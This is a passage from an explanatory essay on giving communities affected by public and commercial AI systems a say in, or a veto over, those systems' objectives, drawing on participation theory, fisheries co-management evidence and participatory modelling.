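# Letting affected communities set and override the objectives of AI systems that govern them

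## What does it mean for an AI system to govern people who do not use it?

Governments and companies use AI systems to rank, screen and watch people, and to decide who gets a scarce service first. Most of the people affected did not choose the system and do not operate it, and many have never heard of it. Writers in computer science, political theory and public administration have asked whether these people should help set the system's objectives and be able to change or stop it. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) argues that a simple statistical regression raises many of the same political issues as a deep neural network when an institution uses it to automate decisions.

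When a person applies for a housing benefit, a program at the agency may score the application for signs of fraud before a clerk opens it. A resident who walks to the shop past police cameras, such as Detroit's, may appear in footage that officers can run through face-recognition software. If someone phones a child-welfare hotline about a family, a screening tool of the kind that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced can give the call screener a risk score for the family, and the parents may never learn that the score exists.

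The agency, the police department and the county are the operators, because they chose the system and set its terms. The clerk, the officer and the call screener are its users. The applicant, the resident and the family are affected non-users, people whose treatment depends on an AI system that someone else chose and operates. Researchers use several names for this group. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) calls patients and legal clients "decision-subjects". *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) takes the term "indirect stakeholders" from value-sensitive design, a method for building ethical values into technology. In a medical example from *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor using it prescribes 50 mg, and the patient is affected by the result.

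That doctor could disregard the recommendation, but the patient could not. Users sometimes protect the people affected by a system. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* reports that professionals worried AI tools would miss relevant context or introduce stereotypes, and such worries may make them slower to adopt a tool. But this protection depends on users being conscientious and having enough time.

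"Govern" is a fair word here under Lazar's account of power, in which one party has power over another when it can change that person's prospects, options or beliefs. He argues that if the people who design or deploy a system keep effective control of it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. He measures power by its degree (how much it can do to a person), its scope (how much of a life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one party has power over). For example, refusing someone a benefit is severe but narrow, whereas a camera network reaches nearly all passers-by but does little to most of them.

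### The parts of an objective

A system's objective is what its makers build it to achieve, and they set it through several choices. The largest is which problem to solve. A benefits agency can use the same records to build a tool that finds fraudulent claimants or one that finds eligible people who never applied.

Then someone has to pick a target, the measurable quantity a model learns to predict as a stand-in for what people care about. Nobody can directly measure future harm to a child, so a county might train its model on something in its files, such as whether a court later removed the child from home. Removal depends partly on the county's own decisions, so the model learns the agency's habits along with the danger to children. Weights set how much each consideration counts relative to the others. A threshold is the score that triggers an action, such as sending an investigator or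 stopping a payment. A fairness constraint limits how much results may differ between groups, for example by requiring the tool to wrongly flag the same share of each ethnic group.

An invented example shows how much the numbers matter. A town's housing office has one repair crew. Software gives each rented home up to 10 points for the severity of its defect and one point for each month the tenant has waited, also up to 10. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Home A has 8 points for severity and 2 for waiting, while Home B has 5 for severity and 9 for waiting.

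| Weights (severity, waiting) | Home A | Home B | Crew goes first to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 6.4 + 0.4 = 6.8 | 4.0 + 1.8 = 5.8 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 | 2.5 + 4.5 = 7.0 | B |

An engineer can calculate that both homes score 6.2 when the severity weight is 0.7, and that their order flips below that. Measurements can also help choose the weights. If leaks bring ceilings down after six months, that is a reason to give waiting time more weight. But no technical fact settles which weights are right, because the choice also depends on what the town owes a tenant who has waited nine months compared with one who has a worse leak and a shorter wait.

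A group that controls only the weights has less control than it seems to, because the way each factor is scored can also change the ranking. Suppose the tenants win weights of 0.6 for severity and 0.4 for waiting time, which put B ahead of A by 6.6 to 5.6. If the office then awards a waiting point for every two months instead of every month, B's waiting score falls to 4.5 and A's to 1. A now leads by 5.2 to 4.8, even though the weights are the same. Similarly, if the office measures severity by the cost of the repair, mould in a child's bedroom will score low.

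*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) cites earlier work showing that data-driven systems can reinforce inequality when political choices are presented as technical parameters. It also catalogues 131 projects that gave affected people, their representatives or frontline staff some documented influence over an AI system. They mostly had that influence during problem framing, evaluation and governance, and less often during model development or training. Much of the scaling and weighting happens during development, so people may well help frame the problem without helping to set the scales and weights.

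Letting people vote on the weights would not answer every objection, either. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Saetra et al. (2022) criticize researchers who call a system democratic because it aggregates citizens' preferences about its objective. They argue that democracy takes more than majority voting and a search for the most popular policy.

### Overriding a decision, a rule or a whole system

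An override is the power to set aside a system's output in one case, change its rule, or suspend or end its use. At each level, affected non-users may have a veto, meaning their decision binds the operator, or they may only give advice, which the operator is free to ignore. The possibilities for the repair queue are as follows.

| Level | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | B's tenant complains, and the office may still send the crew to A | A tenants' panel can order the crew to B |
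| The rule | Tenants answer a survey about the weights | No weights take effect until the tenants' association agrees |
| The whole system | The office holds a hearing on whether to keep the queue | The association can switch the queue off |

Overturning one decision does not change the rule behind it, so next month another home like B loses in the same way. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that existing rights to an explanation, or to contest a decision, mostly let an individual correct or clarify an output. They propose a right that would let communities shape objectives, data practices and risk thresholds. It is easy to lose sight of the system as a whole. Young (2025) observes in *Participatory AI?* that participatory design, which began in the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s, now tends to focus on improving existing products, which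 gives people fewer chances to question a system's premise.

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the classic account of the gap between advice and power. Sherry Arnstein had been an adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a 1960s federal programme for poor neighbourhoods in American cities, and she arranged what she had seen on eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear and speak. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give them a share of the decision.

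For an override, the important distinction is between placation and partnership. Residents on a placation committee can give as much advice as they like, but officials keep the right to judge it. Philadelphia's residents gained more power than this. They threatened to protest against the city's grant application, rewrote its section on participation, and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. The city's planners could not send a plan to the council until the residents' organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated an agreement. This veto was still limited, because federal law gave the city council the final decision.

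Arnstein describes a case from Providence, Rhode Island, that could also serve as a warning about algorithms. The city proposed six small playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, four of them in the white part. When black representatives raised this, an official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most residents did not follow it and endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed within the budget. Arnstein counted about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities that shared power with citizens to a significant degree, and in all but one of them angry citizens had forced the city to do so. Mushkani and colleagues conclude that ordinary AI practice informs or consults users at best. Affected non-users presumably have even less influence.

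Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, calls the ladder "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool. It mixes a scale of influence with a scale of approval, he argues, as if more power for citizens were always better, when sometimes a consultative role suits them more. He would ask three things of any arrangement:

- Who takes part? Most forums are open to all comers, and these tend to draw wealthier and better-educated people. Organisers can also recruit from groups that usually stay away, pick people at random, or rely on unpaid or professional representatives.
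- How do they communicate and decide? Many people at a public meeting only listen. Others state a preference or work one out in discussion, and some forums go on to bargain or to deliberate towards a joint decision.
- With what authority? At the weak end, taking part edifies the participant and changes nothing else. Above that come influence through public opinion, formal advice, joint government with officials, and direct authority over decisions or money.

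One of Arnstein's own cases supports him. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions instead. The residents were only consulted, but they changed which problem the planners tried to solve, and that choice is the largest part of any objective. Consultation worked because the planners were willing to listen. In New Haven, an official asked a hostile crowd for a show of hands on whether it favoured a health clinic, and officials described that meeting as participation too. Advice may be enough where officials lack a fact and want it, but where they and the residents want different things, as they may over the weights in a repair queue, only a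 veto gives the residents any assurance.

### Who has a claim to a say

The argument for giving affected non-users any of this power usually starts from the intuition, described in *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017), that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the general form of this idea to a maxim of Roman law. Many attribute its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl had doubts almost immediately, and quoted a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

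"Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives", a 2007 article by the philosopher Robert Goodin, argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, then ideally nearly every person alive would have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere". *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) reconstructs the argument, which also applies to the repair queue. If the crew can go to either A or B, only the tenants of the place it goes to will see a change. If a say belongs only to people whom the decision actually changes, nobody can tell who has one until the crew has left. So the principle must cover everyone whom any available option might affect. But the crew's wages could also have paid for a nurse, or for famine relief abroad, so by that reasoning nobody is left out. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends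 the narrower version, about actual effects, against Goodin's charge that it is incoherent. Lagerspetz holds that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of showing where the boundary lies.

Giving a vote to people whom a decision does not affect can drown out those it does. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, sees no problem, because people with no stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones, and objects that real voters act on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices. Lagerspetz's argument is the stronger one for AI systems. Families reported to a child-welfare hotline, for example, are a small part of any electorate, and many other voters have opinions about them. Young sees a similar risk in citizens' assemblies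 on AI. Organisers draw the members at random from the general public, so the views of people with little at stake may dilute the concerns of those with most.

The main rival, the "all-subjected" principle, bases a person's say on being subject to authority instead of being affected by decisions. In one version that Andrić (2020) sets out, a person should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if it legally binds them. This fits a state agency that can compel a family to open its door. It fits private lenders and employers badly, because a low score from either legally binds nobody but can still shut a person out of many opportunities. The principle's boundary is also less firm than it looks. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin notes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting or terrorism,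 so this principle too would extend the vote far beyond present electorates. The political scientist Erman applies the all-affected principle to decisions in general and the all-subjected principle to coercive ones.

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any general principle can settle who should make a decision. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone else's choice of whom to marry but has no claim to a vote on it, and the same is true of candidates for a university post. She separates the question of who should decide from how to decide, and suggests that being affected more often gives a person a claim to be considered than a claim to decide. Her hiring example is a problem for anyone who wants affected people to control AI, because AI systems screen job applicants. But it is strongest as an objection to letting people override decisions in their own cases. Job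 seekers as a group might still be entitled to a say in a formula that screens thousands of them, even if no candidate should vote on her own appointment.

Consulting only affected people can also exclude people who should have a say. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) imagines a legislator whom the people of Earth have elected but who lives light-years away, where no system on Earth can affect its livelihood. A designer who consults only affected people would not consult this legislator about software that predicts reoffending, although the legislator has a mandate to decide on it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in AI governance altogether, arguing among other things that the call for it rests on weak grounds.

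These objections weigh most heavily against the idea that being affected determines who gets a vote. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. When a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no way to influence it, something may be wrong and the decision deserves scrutiny. The benefit applicant and the family on the hotline both meet this test, and applying it requires no theory of world government. Designers face the same problem of deciding whom to include. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) offers no formula, but suggests asking who lacks representation in design decisions and who is most likely to be harmed.

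### Comparisons from outside AI

Few AI projects have given affected non-users a binding say, so much of the evidence has to come from practices with a longer record. In co-management, a government and the local users of a resource, such as a fishing ground, share decisions about it. In participatory modelling, analysts build or revise a formal model with people who have a stake in the decision it informs. Both can involve the same kinds of choice as the repair queue. Someone decides what to measure, how much each consideration counts and at what threshold fishing must stop, and other people's livelihoods depend on those decisions.

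The comparison with fishers is weakest on organisation. Fishers tend to know one another, return to the same harbours each season, and can make a rule hard to enforce. Benefit applicants rarely meet, may pass through the system only once, and may not know that anyone has scored them. Young notes that community-based methods rely on durable partnerships and are hard to apply to commercial AI, which reaches countless communities at once. Mushkani and colleagues, who borrow their own model from city planning, concede that AI, unlike a city, is opaque and keeps changing. A child-welfare model also differs from a fishery model because it describes the same people who would sit on the panel. They know things about their own lives that no record holds, but they also have reasons to be careful about what they tell the county.

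## What happened when governments shared control of fisheries and wildlife with local people?

Governments have often tried co-management after central control of a fishery failed. A ministry can announce a closed season, but small boats land many species at scattered beaches, and few ministries can afford to watch them all. *A systematic review of co-managed small-scale fisheries* (d'Armengol, Prieto Castillo and colleagues, 2018) covers 91 published cases from 37 countries. Most were on the coast, and where income was reported, fishing was nearly always the users' main source.

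### From a law to a penalty

Co-management usually starts with a law. Of the 71 cases that describe the legal position, 67 had national legislation that favoured co-management. A village can agree to leave a reef alone, but fishers from elsewhere can ignore the agreement until the state recognises it. About half of the fisheries whose earlier status is known had been open to anyone. In 47 cases, co-management gave users rights over a particular stretch of water, sometimes along with permits for certain species.

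The government and the fishers then form a partnership, often with a joint board or committee. In 46 cases the partnership included only officials and users' representatives. The other 45 brought in outsiders such as a conservation group or a research centre, mainly for their expertise. The partners write the rules together, which may be quotas, closed seasons, limits on gear or no-fishing areas. Some also agree in advance on a formula for the catch limit. When fishers in Indonesia helped design a coastal management plan, the rules fitted local ecological conditions better, more people obeyed them, and the plan banned some very harmful fishing methods.

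Someone then has to watch the water and punish offenders. *Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems* (Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues, 2012) studied 42 co-management arrangements in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. People reported better compliance where penalties rose with the number and seriousness of a person's offences. Equipment also mattered, because some fishers who paddled or sailed out to confront intruders arrived after the intruders had left in motorboats. *Enforcement, deterrence, and compliance in co-managed small-scale fisheries* (2024), a global review, found the highest compliance where formal and informal enforcement worked together.

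Researchers sort these arrangements into five types by who makes the final decision, and d'Armengol and colleagues could identify the type in 48 of their 91 cases.

| Type | Who decides | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | The government decides and tells the users | 2 |
| Consultative | The government asks the users, then decides | 9 |
| Cooperative | The two share power equally, at least in theory | 17 |
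| Advisory | The users decide and the government endorses it | 16 |
| Informative | The users decide and want only legal backing | 4 |

The label "advisory" is confusing because here the users advise and the government agrees. On paper, users held at least half the power in 37 of the 48 cases, a far higher share than Arnstein found in Model Cities. But the published studies of the other 43 fisheries do not make clear who decides, which is a large gap in research on power sharing.

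### A divided last word in Nunavut

Canada's Nunavut Agreement of 1993, a land-claims treaty between the Inuit of the eastern Arctic and the Crown, divides final authority over wildlife in unusual detail. It created the nine-member Nunavut Wildlife Management Board. Inuit organisations appoint four members, governments appoint four, and the board nominates its own chair. Among other things, the board decides how many polar bears, caribou or whales hunters may take from a population.

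The board sends each decision to the responsible minister before publishing it. The minister can accept it, or disallow it and give written reasons. If the minister disallows it, the board reconsiders in light of those reasons and makes a final decision, which the minister can accept, reject or vary, again with reasons. The treaty lets the board or a minister restrict Inuit harvesting only as far as necessary for conservation, for public health or safety, or to carry out the treaty's own rules on sharing the harvest. Philadelphia's residents had no comparable protection once their plan reached the city council. Many of the disagreements in Nunavut concern how much weight to give hunters' observations relative to survey counts.

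The board can only advise on waters beyond the settlement area, where one of the best-known disputes arose. In 1997 the federal fisheries minister raised the quota for turbot in Davis Strait but reduced Nunavut's share of it. Nunavut Tunngavik, the organisation that represents Inuit under the treaty, took the minister to the Federal Court. The judge found that the minister had not properly considered the board's advice, and set the decision aside. The ruling was a limited win for the board, because the court enforced the minister's duty to consider its advice but left the minister with the power to set the quota.

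### What the evaluations found

Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, scored 130 co-managed fisheries on eight outcomes, including community empowerment, the abundance of fish and the price of the catch. Forty per cent did well on at least six outcomes, and 17 per cent did well on one or none. A review by d'Armengol and colleagues had similarly favourable results, with one or more positive outcomes in 76 per cent of cases, mixed results in 17 per cent and failure in 7 per cent.

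Improvement in "one or more" outcomes is a low bar, though. Participation rose in 67 of the 71 cases that reported on it, but that is close to true by definition, because a government that sets up a joint board has already increased participation. Other results are more informative. Compliance rose in 34 of 48 cases, catches in 16 of 24 and income in 14 of 17. Fish became more abundant in 20 of 29 cases and scarcer in five. More than two thirds of the 91 cases have no result for abundance.

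Cinner and colleagues sent divers to count fish and found about 350 kilograms per hectare on co-managed reefs, compared with 177 on similar reefs without local management and 619 where nobody was allowed to fish. Of the 960 fishers and other resource users they interviewed, 54 per cent thought co-management had improved their livelihoods, and 88 per cent reported that people mostly or fully obeyed the rules.

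Whitehouse and Fowler (2018) pooled results from separate studies in a meta-analysis and found less encouraging results. They retrieved 391 papers but could use only 32, mostly because the others described an arrangement without data on its effects. For 17 samples they could calculate a response ratio, which is the average score under co-management divided by the average score beforehand or at a comparison site. A ratio of 1.43 means the score was 43 per cent higher under co-management. Much of the data came from interviews in which people rated their fishery, typically from 1 to 10.

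| What people rated | Response ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users' control over the fishery | 1.48 | 1.25 to 1.76 |
| Compliance with rules | 1.43 | 1.25 to 1.64 |
| Influence over decisions | 1.37 | 1.17 to 1.61 |
| Participation | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.64 |
| Condition of the fish stock | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.91 |

So people felt more in control of a fishery they thought was getting worse. Income, conflict and access to the fishery showed no consistent change. Whitehouse and Fowler point out that governments often turn to co-management as a last resort, when the stock is already falling.

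This may also explain why their result seems to contradict the divers' counts. If two bays each start with 100 tonnes of fish, the co-managed bay might have 80 tonnes five years later and the unmanaged one 50. Comparing the co-managed bay with its own past shows a 20 per cent loss, while comparing it with the other bay shows that co-management left 60 per cent more fish. Both findings are correct, but only the second comparison measures the effect of co-management, and it assumes that the bays would otherwise have fared alike.

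An earlier review, *Assessing the impact of fisheries co-management interventions in developing countries* (Evans, Cherrett and Pemsl, 2011), was more positive. It concluded that co-management benefited users overall, and Whitehouse and Fowler note that it found gains in both household income and the condition of the stock. But most of its data came from the Philippines, and few generalisations held without them. The newer review has the same weakness, since ten of its 17 samples came from the Philippines. About a third of the schemes appear in both reviews, so the reviews are not independent tests.

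Cohen, Roscher and colleagues (2021) studied fisheries co-management in Bangladesh, Cambodia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Their report, *Characteristics and performance of fisheries co-management in Asia*, describes positive trends across social, ecological and governance indicators. But results swung widely between improvement and decline from year to year, so an evaluation based on a single visit could easily reflect a good or bad year rather than the longer trend.

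The results are weakest for fairness, which matters most to anyone who wants to give power to people who have little of it. Researchers have also measured it the least. Cinner and colleagues found that wealthier users were more likely to benefit, but saw no sign that poorer users lost out. Of the 91 cases that d'Armengol and colleagues reviewed, only 14 reported on inequalities of power. Co-management reduced these inequalities in four cases, reinforced them in three and ignored them in seven. Twelve cases reported on how fairly people shared the benefits, and fairness improved in five. Only 22 mentioned gender diversity among the participants.

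### Did sharing power cause the gains?

Most of the evidence cannot separate the effect of co-management from the effects of other changes in the fishery. Of the 66 cases in d'Armengol and colleagues' review that describe their research design, 54 compared the fishery with an earlier baseline and only 23 used a comparison group. In 44 cases, researchers relied on people's perceptions to establish the baseline. People who have served on a co-management committee may well remember the time before it as worse than it was.

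Cinner and colleagues chose their 42 co-managed sites to cover a wide range of conditions, so the sites are not a random sample of co-managed reefs. The figures for unmanaged reefs came from parallel studies. Communities with plenty of fish left may also be more willing to protect them, in which case some of the difference between the reefs would have existed without co-management. d'Armengol and colleagues included only academic publications in English, and they suspect that research funding influenced where studies were done. Foreign donors paid for several of the Asian projects and wanted them evaluated.

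O'Garra (2023) describes the same problem in community-based management of natural resources generally, where results are mixed and few studies control for other explanations. In *Linking small-scale fisheries co-management to U.N. Sustainable Development Goals*, Smallhorn-West, Cohen and colleagues (2022) found that "leaps of logic and assumptions are prevalent" in how people plan and evaluate co-management. For example, an evaluator might record a bigger catch and assume that local children eat better, although the fishers may have sold the extra fish to a hotel. Smallhorn-West and colleagues advise keeping the ultimate goals in mind when judging results. In a later guide, Smallhorn-West and others (2023) add that badly implemented co-management can be worse than no management.

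Better data alone would not show whether sharing power caused an improvement. Many of these fisheries used to be open to everyone, so a before-and-after comparison is often with a period that had no effective rules. An improvement could therefore come from having rules, whoever wrote them. To find out, researchers would need to compare co-managed fisheries with ones that a competent government ran alone, and the reviews contain few such comparisons.

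*Governance Arrangements That Fit Social-Ecological Context Are Associated With Fishery Sustainability* (Nenadović, Giron and colleagues, 2026) examined 482 fishing organisations in 52 communities in Baja California Sur, Mexico. Some were cooperatives, whose members own permits jointly and make decisions democratically. Others belonged to patrons, who hold the permits for two or more boats and hire people to fish. The researchers used official landing records from 2005 to 2016 to estimate, for each stock, whether too few fish remained and whether boats were catching them too fast. They then graded every organisation's catch from poor to healthy.

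As the researchers had expected, neither form was better everywhere. Fishers could fish sustainably under either form where the social and ecological conditions suited it. The study compares ways fishers organise themselves, so it does not test co-management directly, and its stock estimates depend on catch records that can be misleading. Still, it is evidence against the hope that democratic control alone will protect a resource.

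The evidence that co-management improves compliance and people's sense of control is fairly strong. Several reviews agree on this, though they rely mostly on what people told interviewers. There is also decent evidence that co-managed reefs hold more fish than unmanaged ones. It is still largely unknown whether a shared board does better than a good ministry.

### Which conditions went with success

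Gutiérrez and colleagues ranked leadership as the most important condition for successful co-management. According to the University of Washington, where the research was done, their analysis showed that co-management typically fails without prominent local leaders and a cohesive community. It also needs incentives such as a secure share of the catch, and protected areas, especially ones that local people propose and monitor. In Resilience's *In novel approach to fisheries, fishermen manage the catch*, Gutiérrez recalls fisheries where the leaders were mostly out for themselves and were not effective. The finding about leadership is plausible, but it is easier to recognise a great leader after a fishery has recovered than before.

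Studies disagree about how much government support matters. Whitehouse and Fowler link success to official backing, money and dedicated staff, and describe schemes that collapsed into rule-breaking because nobody funded enforcement. But in the analysis by Gutiérrez and colleagues, support from local authorities was among the least important factors. Hilborn's explanation is that in much of the world central governments have "little impact on what actually happens on the water". The two findings may concern different kinds of support. A law that recognises fishers' rights can help even if no official ever visits, whereas patrols need continuing funding. d'Armengol and colleagues found supportive laws in a high share of cases, but they looked only at fisheries that already had co-management. Without a comparison to places where co-management never started, we can't tell how much the laws contributed.

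The most striking number in their review was for partnerships that included a range of interests, where the ratio in favour of improved processes over no change was 13.5. But the reported standard deviation was 14.8, so the true effect could be much smaller. They also tested so many pairs of factors and outcomes that some will look related by chance. None of their models combining several factors gave a significant result.

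In the review, partnerships that practiced adaptive management, experimenting and revising their rules as conditions changed, tended to have greater adaptive capacity and somewhat less conflict. The link with adaptive capacity is unsurprising, since a group that keeps changing its rules is already showing that it can adapt. Still, partnerships need flexibility. One in the review could not cope with natural swings in its fishery, and the stock was depleted within three years.

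It also looks doubtful that schemes need years to succeed. Whitehouse and Fowler found no correlation between a scheme's age and its results across all their cases. They argue, though, that schemes take years to become established, and note that the most successful had run for at least six. Many of the schemes were young, so the question is still open.

Cinner and colleagues found that design features such as graduated penalties went with better livelihoods and compliance but had little effect on the amount of fish. The amount of fish depended much more on how heavily people relied on the sea and how easily they could reach a market. Exclusive fishing rights, a standard recommendation, had the lowest compliance of any type of rule they examined. Marriages between members and outsiders had made it unclear who belonged, and few communities could police the boundary.

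Sharing power can also bring disputes into the open. In d'Armengol and colleagues' review, conflict fell in 14 of the 42 cases that reported on it, rose in eight and stayed the same in 20. It was less likely to fall when community representatives took part, and the researchers suggest that these representatives raised grievances that nobody had voiced before. On the Great Barrier Reef, the management plan provided for Indigenous people's traditional hunting of endangered species, and conflict with tour operators and other residents grew. Such increases are not always failures, since some people may have given up complaining in fisheries with little open conflict.

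The effects of co-management also seem to depend on what it replaces. Where it replaced national control, conflict eased in 10 of 15 cases. Where it replaced a community's own customary system, conflict eased in only one of six, and power became more unequal in two of the four cases with information on it. These numbers are too small to be statistically significant, but they fit a simple explanation. When control is shared with the government, people who had none gain some, while people who used to run things themselves lose some.

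### What carries over to AI systems

Fishers have bargaining power even without a legal right to a seat on a board, because they do the catching. A quota works only if hundreds of them keep to it, and a government without patrol boats needs their consent. This is probably a large part of why governments shared control. A family with a risk score has no similar cooperation to withhold, because the county calculates the score from records it already has and doesn't need the family's agreement. Someone who refuses to fill in a benefit application loses the benefit but doesn't make the agency's fraud model work any worse.

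Some operators do depend on the continued work or cooperation of the people their systems govern. A delivery company that uses software to assign jobs needs drivers to accept them, so drivers who all log off on a Friday evening are in much the same position as fishers. The fisheries evidence is a reasonable guide in such cases. Elsewhere, affected people would need some other source of pressure, such as a court, an election or a law that forbids the operator to run the system without their agreement. Nunavut is the more useful model there, because the board's role rests on a treaty that a court will enforce. Its two rounds of decision and written reasons would be easy to copy. If the tenants' association in the repair-queue example had the same rights, the housing office could still overrule its choice of weights, but only on listed grounds and after giving written reasons twice.

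A fisheries board monitors the fishers, since they are the ones who might break the rules. With an AI system, the likely rule-breaker is the operator, so the tenants would have to monitor it. The operator could agree to the tenants' weights and then quietly change how the system scores waiting time. The findings on graduated penalties concern poor fishers facing their neighbours, and they give little idea of what would make a city department or a software company comply. At the least, the tenants would need access to the code and the logs, and someone they trust who can read them.

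Shared control of AI systems is also unlikely to bring as large an improvement as it did in fisheries. Many fisheries went from no working rules to some rules, while an agency that adopts an AI system usually already has rules, staff and an appeals process. The closer comparison is between a fishery run by a shared board and one run by a competent ministry, and this is where the fisheries research has the least evidence.

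The lesson about measurement does apply to AI systems. Fishers reported more influence and control over stocks even though they believed those stocks were shrinking, so a panel's satisfaction with its role is poor evidence that a system treats people better. A housing office that gives tenants control of the repair queue should record how long repairs take, and for whom, before the tenants' first meeting. It should keep similar records in a district where nothing has changed.

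## What has changed when stakeholders helped to build the model?

A fisheries board usually needs a model to decide how many tonnes of fish boats may land, and whoever built the model has already chosen what to count. Participatory modelling lets people with a stake in the decision help make that choice. *Evaluating Participatory Modeling* (Jones, Perez and colleagues, 2008) treats model building as a subjective process, so it matters whose assumptions go into the model.

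The reasons for involving people are roughly normative (they may have a right to take part), substantive (they may know things that the modellers don't) or instrumental (they may accept the result more readily). An agency that cares only about acceptance can hold many workshops without letting participants change the objective.

### From framing the problem to using the result

Suppose forty farms share an irrigation canal, and the water authority wants a formula for dividing the water in dry years. A farmer could take part at any of these steps.

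| Step | What the farmer might contribute | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | The canal leaks, so the authority should consider repairs as well as rationing | Can replace it altogether |
| Choosing measures | Count the farms that lose a crop, as well as the total harvest | Changes what the formula aims at |
| Building the model | Her lower field survives twelve days without water | None, because this is data |
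| Choosing formulas to test | Every farm should get a minimum share | Adds a constraint, if the authority adopts it |
| Weighing the results | She would give up some of the total harvest to protect small farms | Changes the weights, if the authority agrees |
| Deciding | A vote, or advice | Depends on whether she has a veto |

A farmer who joins only when the modellers need numbers will make the model more accurate but won't change its aim. People can contribute more at that stage if they help decide how the model works, as residents did with a flood model at Pickering in northern England.

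Group model building comes from system dynamics, a method for modelling feedback over time. A facilitator asks the group what causes what and draws the answers as arrows. Farmers might explain that those upstream take water early when they expect a drought, which makes their neighbours downstream do the same. A modeller turns the arrows into equations, runs them, and brings the results back for the group to correct.

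Companion modelling, which French researchers developed, adds role-playing games. The farmers would play through several dry seasons with tokens for water, and upstream and downstream farmers might swap places. The researchers would then build an agent-based model, which simulates individuals who each follow their own rules, and base those rules partly on how the farmers played. A farmer who can't read an equation can still object that nobody in the valley would behave like the simulated farmers. But the researchers usually design the game, and if it doesn't let players repair the canal, they won't discover that repairs work better than rationing.

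### What the evaluations found

The Protocol of Canberra, which Jones and colleagues developed, compares what a project's team expected with what the participants experienced. An evaluator fills in a "Designers Questionnaire" by interviewing the team and reading its documents. The questionnaire covers the local context, the aims, each method the team used and the effect the team expected from it. The evaluator then interviews participants using a "Participants Evaluation Guide". For example, if the team ran a game to help upstream farmers understand shortages downstream, the evaluator can ask the farmers whether it did.

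Jones and colleagues tried the protocol on two projects in Australia and one in Kiribati, and published a journal version in 2009. The protocol was part of a larger plan to compare 30 projects, most of them companion modelling. One of its better features is a question about how far the researchers influenced the outcome. But it can't show what would have happened in the valley without the project.

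Reviews of the field mostly report that people learned something and agreed more than before. *Group Model Building Effectiveness* (Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, 2002) reviewed 107 cases. Most of those that looked for learning, agreement or commitment to the results reported some. But few had a comparison group, and many relied on the modellers' own observations.

Sandker and colleagues (2010) studied modelling with stakeholders in six places in Africa and Asia where conservation competed with development. Some participants were enthusiastic about the modelling, and in some cases it had an effect beyond the workshop. It helped most at the exploratory stage, when people were still working out what was driving change and what trade-offs they faced.

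The European JAKFISH project invited stakeholders in four fisheries (western Baltic herring, central Baltic herring, North Sea Norway lobster and Mediterranean swordfish) to help frame the problem and evaluate the scientists' models. Röckmann and colleagues (2012) concluded that the modelling gave structure to arguments about uncertainty and could help people learn together. They also concluded that framing the problem jointly was the crucial step and that building a model should not be the priority.

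Effects on decisions are much harder to show than effects on learning. An organiser can measure learning with a questionnaire when the workshops end, but the decision may come three years later, after a drought or an election. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the same valley without the workshops. An authority willing to invite farmers in may already have been willing to change its formula, and the farmers who accept may be the ones most ready to compromise. A model's main effect can also be that people drop a bad option early, which leaves no sign in the final decision.

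### An open invitation to choose a formula for herring

The records of the Atlantic herring case in New England are detailed enough to follow it from the first workshop to the law. About 35 boats fish for herring there, and lobster fishers use the catch as bait. Tuna, cod, whales and seabirds eat herring, so whale-watching companies and tuna fishers have a stake in the catch limit even if they don't fish for herring, much as people affected by an AI system have a stake in it even if they don't use it.

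The New England Fishery Management Council, which writes the fishing rules for the region's federal waters, wanted a long-term control rule, a formula that sets a catch limit from the estimated size of the fish stock. To choose one, it used management strategy evaluation for the first time. In this method, a computer simulates the fish, the scientists' imperfect surveys, the control rule and the boats over many years. Each year's catch changes the next year's stock, which affects the next survey and catch limit. Analysts run many rules through the same simulation and score the results. Goethel, Lucey and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the feedback loop*, compare the method to testing a car's safety system in a laboratory before driving into rush-hour traffic. They also note that many such evaluations have had little input from stakeholders, although science alone can't determine which trade-off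 to accept.

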